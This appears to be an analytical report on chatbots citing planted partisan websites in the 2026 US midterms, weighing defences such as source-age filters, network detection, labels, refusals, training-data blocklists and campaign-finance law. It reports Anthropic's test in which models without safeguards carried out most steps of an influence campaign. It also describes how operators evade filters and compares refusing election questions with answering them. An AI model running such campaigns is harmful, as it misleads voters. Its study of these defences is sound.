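In late October, OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center, or "war room", that would run until officials had counted all the votes. Anthropic set one up too. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, reported that neither company had done this before and that the teams would watch for abuse on their own platforms.

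Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, describes OpenAI's effort as preventing its models from going rogue or people from using them in ways that break its terms. This is different from watching for planted websites. Josh Lawson, who leads the company's work on civic risk, gave the example of fake photographs. If someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of long queues at a polling station, it now draws a cartoon, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026).

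OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans people from using the company's products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. If the operator of the 37 sites wrote the "stronger choice" pages with ChatGPT, that probably broke the rule, and OpenAI could close the account. But an operator who uses a downloadable model, as CopyCop does, doesn't need an account. The rule also doesn't cover what happens when ChatGPT's search finds the finished page. On search, OpenAI writes only, in general terms, that it is continuing to refine how web search surfaces helpful information.

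The companies are stricter about advertising. OpenAI refuses political ads. Google requires political advertisers to verify their identity and election ads to carry a "paid for by" line (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). An operator who tried to buy an ad for the Beacon would therefore be refused or have to verify their identity, but a chatbot can cite the same page at no charge to the operator and without anyone checking who runs it.

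Anthropic has also tested whether its models could run an entire influence campaign without a person directing each step. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's newest models at the time refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. Without safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. An operator with a similarly capable model and no safeguards could build a network of sites with less work than the 37 sites took.

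### Ranking by age and reputation

A search system could ignore very new websites when answering questions about an election. The 37 sites were 49 days old on election day, so a rule that excluded sites younger than 90 days would have kept them all out for the whole campaign. But the Alaska Independent's owner registered its address on 30 May, so the rule would have stopped excluding that site on 28 August, four weeks before NewsGuard published its audit.

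No one has published a measurement of how such a rule affects chatbots' answers. The closest evidence is that Gemini cited older partisan sites in NewsGuard's audit but none of the new ones in NPR's test. An age or reputation filter would produce that pattern, but the two tests differed in too many ways to prove that a filter caused it.

An operator can get around an age rule by registering domains early. Domain sellers charge by the year, so registering the 37 names in November 2025 would have cost about the same as registering them in September 2026. An operator can also buy a lapsed domain, which gives the site an older history. A reputation based on links from established websites is harder to get quickly, but honest sites also need years to build one.

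These filters would hurt new local outlets most. Suppose three reporters start a news site in Millbrook in August after their newspaper closes. Under a 90-day rule, a chatbot couldn't use their coverage of the council race until November, when the election is over or nearly over, even if they were the only reporters at the candidates' forum.

NewsGuard sells a chatbot with a very strict filter. The chatbot, NewsGuard AI, draws only on sites that the company's journalists have rated as generally reliable, which NewsGuard puts at about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated. NewsGuard promotes it as free of hoaxes from Russian and Chinese disinformation networks and of sites that pose as local news. A list of approved sites should keep out an unknown imitation newspaper, but it also keeps out the three reporters' site until NewsGuard has reviewed it.

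A less strict rule would let a chatbot use a new site for a fact that an older source confirms, but not as the only basis for an answer. This would help in a House race that several newspapers cover. In a council race, where the new site may be the only source, the chatbot would have to leave the information out or say plainly that it comes from one new and unknown website.

### Finding linked sites

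Companies can look for networks instead of judging sites one at a time. Registration times, shared security certificates and repeated template text help connect sites, as they did for VisionHeight. Once a search system has found a network, it can treat all the sites as one source without removing them. The Millbrook Ledger and the Millbrook Voter Report, both run by Ellen Marsh's fictional consultant, would then take up one place in the results instead of two. That would also reduce repetition, which strongly influenced the models Schuster and colleagues tested.

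ChatGPT was still citing the network of 37 sites more than a week after VisionHeight published its findings, which suggests that finding the sites was not the main obstacle. OpenAI either hadn't seen the findings or hadn't acted on them.

Government agencies used to help pass such warnings along. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that much of the federal system for sharing information about election threats had disappeared over the previous year and a half. That system connected election officials, security agencies and private companies. He was speaking about election security in general, but the loss leaves more of the work to security firms and reporters, who choose for themselves what to investigate.

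An operator who knows how investigators connect sites can vary the templates and spread purchases across several weeks and sellers. This takes more effort than a single bulk order, and an operator who forgets once may expose the whole network.

Wrong accusations are the main cost, and even an accurate detector can make many. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 small local websites belong to hidden political networks. A detector finds 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

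$$1{,}000 \times 0.90 = 900 \qquad 99{,}000 \times 0.01 = 990$$

More than half of the flagged sites would be false positives. Newspaper chains run many titles from one template, and a web designer may register a dozen clients' domains in an afternoon. Shared features therefore justify having a person review a group of sites, but not blocking them automatically.

### Labels that name the backers

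A label leaves the source in the answer and tells the reader who is behind it. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced an upgrade to its browser extension, which now adds a trust score and a link to a longer "Nutrition Label" beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. OpenAI and Google have not adopted the ratings themselves, though the announcement's title, "Reliability Ratings Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses", could suggest that they have. Only subscribers see the scores and links, as the passage quoted in beSpacific's *NewsGuard’s Reliability Ratings Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses* shows.

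NewsGuard earns money from the extension, from licensing its ratings to AI companies and from its own chatbot. It therefore sells several remedies for the missing warnings that its audit found four months later, which is a reason to be cautious about its implied conclusion that its ratings are the solution.

Chatbots can also tell users who is behind a source. In the August test of foreign propaganda, researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. NPR reported that ChatGPT said the figures seemed to "originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". A company could make this routine by having the system read a site's footer and "about" page before citing it, though this would slow answers slightly.

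It is unclear whether voters would heed a warning about a chatbot's source. In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, which suggests that a warning can reduce a slanted answer's influence. But that warning was about the chatbot, not one of its sources, and people who trust the chatbot may skip a small label beside a link.

Operators can respond by hiding behind companies with meaningless names, as the Morning Mirror's did. An honest label for each of the 37 sites could state only that the owner is unknown and that the site covers one candidate. Even that would help, because voters would probably give such a site less weight than a newspaper with named editors. The same label would also fit some harmless anonymous blogs.

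Researching a site's backers also takes time. If a company labels only the sites it has already investigated, voters may assume that the unlabelled ones are independent, which would benefit new imitation newspapers. It is therefore better to label uninvestigated sites "not yet reviewed" than to leave them unlabelled.

### Refusing or redirecting questions

A chatbot that doesn't answer a question about an election can't repeat claims from a planted page. Gemini declined some of NPR's questions. Bernard found in June that Google's default search still left AI content out of results for searches about elections, but that Gemini and Google's AI Mode had begun to respond. Companies can also implement refusals easily, at least for questions that are obviously about elections.

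Chatbots still answer less obvious questions. Bot Mutiny reports that four of the five chatbots NPR tested for a story on 2 November produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. A voter who is refused an answer may turn to an ordinary search engine, which can also list planted pages, in which case the refusal has protected the company more than the voter.

AI companies also have a reason to avoid refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic both count declining to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure its political bias. Bernard questions whether a refusal is a sign of bias, and links the decision to count refusals to conservative complaints about censorship. Counting them also conflicts with safety, since a model that declines to answer whenever its sources are poor could score worse on the bias test.

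Redirecting works better for questions with an official answer. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, collects registration deadlines and polling places with the help of election officials. OpenAI has put this information into ChatGPT's answers, Google uses it in several products, and Anthropic shows a banner that sends people to the nonprofit's TurboVote service. A fake page with the wrong closing time for the polls is unlikely to affect a chatbot's answer if the chatbot gets closing times from an official database.

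How chatbots redirect users may matter. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products in October for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9 per cent of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. For Michigan's 4th district, where Sean McCann was running, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

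When a banner appears beside a wrong deadline, the voter has to notice that the two disagree, whereas putting correct data in the answer removes the error. This could explain the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, but so could differences in their models and search tools. OpenAI also didn't announce that its integration was live until 20 October, so some of the month's answers may have come before it.

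Redirecting users to an official database doesn't help with questions such as whether Ellen Marsh is better than her opponent on housing, and these are the questions most useful to seeders. A company could have the chatbot answer them from training alone, without a search, but the answers would be out of date and could miss a candidate who had entered the race in June. Anthropic treats frequent searching as a success, although any search can return a planted page. On more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 per cent.

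It would be more useful to direct the chatbot to each candidate's website and to official voting records, and have it attribute each claim. The voter would hear that Marsh's campaign promises cheaper housing and that Marsh voted against a particular bill. Candidates without a website would still be at a disadvantage.

### Filtering training data

Companies have more time to deal with planted pages in training data than in search results. If an investigator identifies a network in October 2026, a developer can still add its addresses to a blocklist and filter out its pages before starting to train a model in 2027, even if the sites have closed by then.

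The usual quality filters and later chatbot training already weaken the effect of planted text, but neither excludes pages based on who paid for them, which a blocklist can do.

Operators can evade a blocklist by getting other websites to repeat their claims. A developer who responds by removing every page that mentions a network also loses the news reports and research that expose it. Strict filters do more damage in languages such as Belarusian, which have less text to replace what is removed. A blocklist is probably enough for a short-lived network about House candidates.

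### What American law requires

Campaign-finance law requires disclosure from people who spend money on federal elections, but a cheap website can escape much of it. Candidates' campaigns, party committees and PACs must put a "paid for by" notice on their public websites and report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Anyone else who independently spends more than $250 urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate must generally report that too. But they need a notice mainly when they buy advertising, and they don't need one on their own websites.

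An unpaid volunteer has even fewer duties. FEC rules exempt individuals' unpaid political activity online, including what they spend on domain names. If one volunteer built the 37 sites at home for about $500, federal law might not require a notice or a report.

If a party committee paid for the sites, omitting the notices would probably be illegal. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which runs the party's House campaigns, told NPR that it was not involved. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the network promoted, said the same. McCann and three Democratic super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates) didn't respond, which is not evidence that any of them paid.

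The duty to report independent spending also depends on whether a page's text clearly urges a vote. The network's opinion sites do urge one, but The Beacon only praises McCann in the style of a news report, which a lawyer could argue is not a call to vote for anyone.

The law also exempts news stories and editorials from press outlets, unless a party, a political committee or a candidate owns or controls the outlet. The exemption means real newspapers don't have to report the cost of an editorial as campaign spending, but sites that imitate newspapers also seek it. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) reports that the Morning Mirror's operators sought the exemption, and that the site promoted Democrats in districts targeted by a group that hides its donors. Regulators can't apply the ownership test if they don't know who owns a site.

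Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC, even against people they can't identify, and the commission can demand records from companies such as domain sellers. But four of its six members must first vote to investigate, and the FEC has gone through long periods without four members. Investigations also rarely end before the election they concern. The FEC has no authority over the network's pages on secretaries of state, judges and city councils. Those pages come under state laws, which vary widely.

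Foreign sponsors face stricter rules. FARA required Clock Tower X to file its contracts and label the pages it produced for Israel. Campaign-finance law bans foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections, so a foreign operator of the 37 sites would be breaking the law even if the sites were properly labelled. Neither law is much use against an anonymous operator abroad.

Two Senate bills that OpenAI supports wouldn't change this. S. 1213 would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates. It might apply to the fake video of James Talarico, but not to accurate praise from a hidden sponsor. S. 2346 would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices. Bernard points out that neither bill seems to place a burden on the companies whose models make deceptive material. Brazil's rules, by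 contrast, restrict what chatbots may answer.

### The free-speech objection

Americans have a right to publish one-sided and anonymous political arguments. The Federalist Papers defended the proposed constitution in 1787 and 1788 under the name "Publius". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. If officials treated partisan websites as abuse, they would have to decide which opinions counted as manipulation, and the party in power could use that authority against its critics.

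AI companies, unlike the government, may choose their sources. But a handful of them now shape what many people read, so excluding partisan sites could keep legitimate arguments from readers. It would also look partisan, because left-leaning sites appeared in three times as many answers as right-leaning ones in NewsGuard's audit. Blocking all 12 sites would have removed more citations from the left, even if the same rule applied to both sides.

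Supporters of disclosure reply that it does not restrict opinion. The operator of the Beacon could publish the same 16 stories about McCann with a line naming whoever paid for them. Renée DiResta told NPR that disclosing the funding, or at least that the sites are connected, "would be obviously the ethical thing to do". The Supreme Court has accepted much of this reasoning. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed companies and unions to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules.

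Disclosure rules would lead some people to stay silent rather than risk their jobs or safety. Legislators usually address this by exempting small spenders, assuming that someone who spends little reaches few people. A network of 37 websites that cost about $500 weakens that assumption. Lowering the spending threshold would cover the network, but it would also cover people much like the woman in Ohio.

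A rule against falsely claiming to be a news outlet would be narrower, because it would still allow anonymous opinion. But officials would have to define "news outlet", and Metric Media's sites might well qualify because they carry some articles by human reporters.
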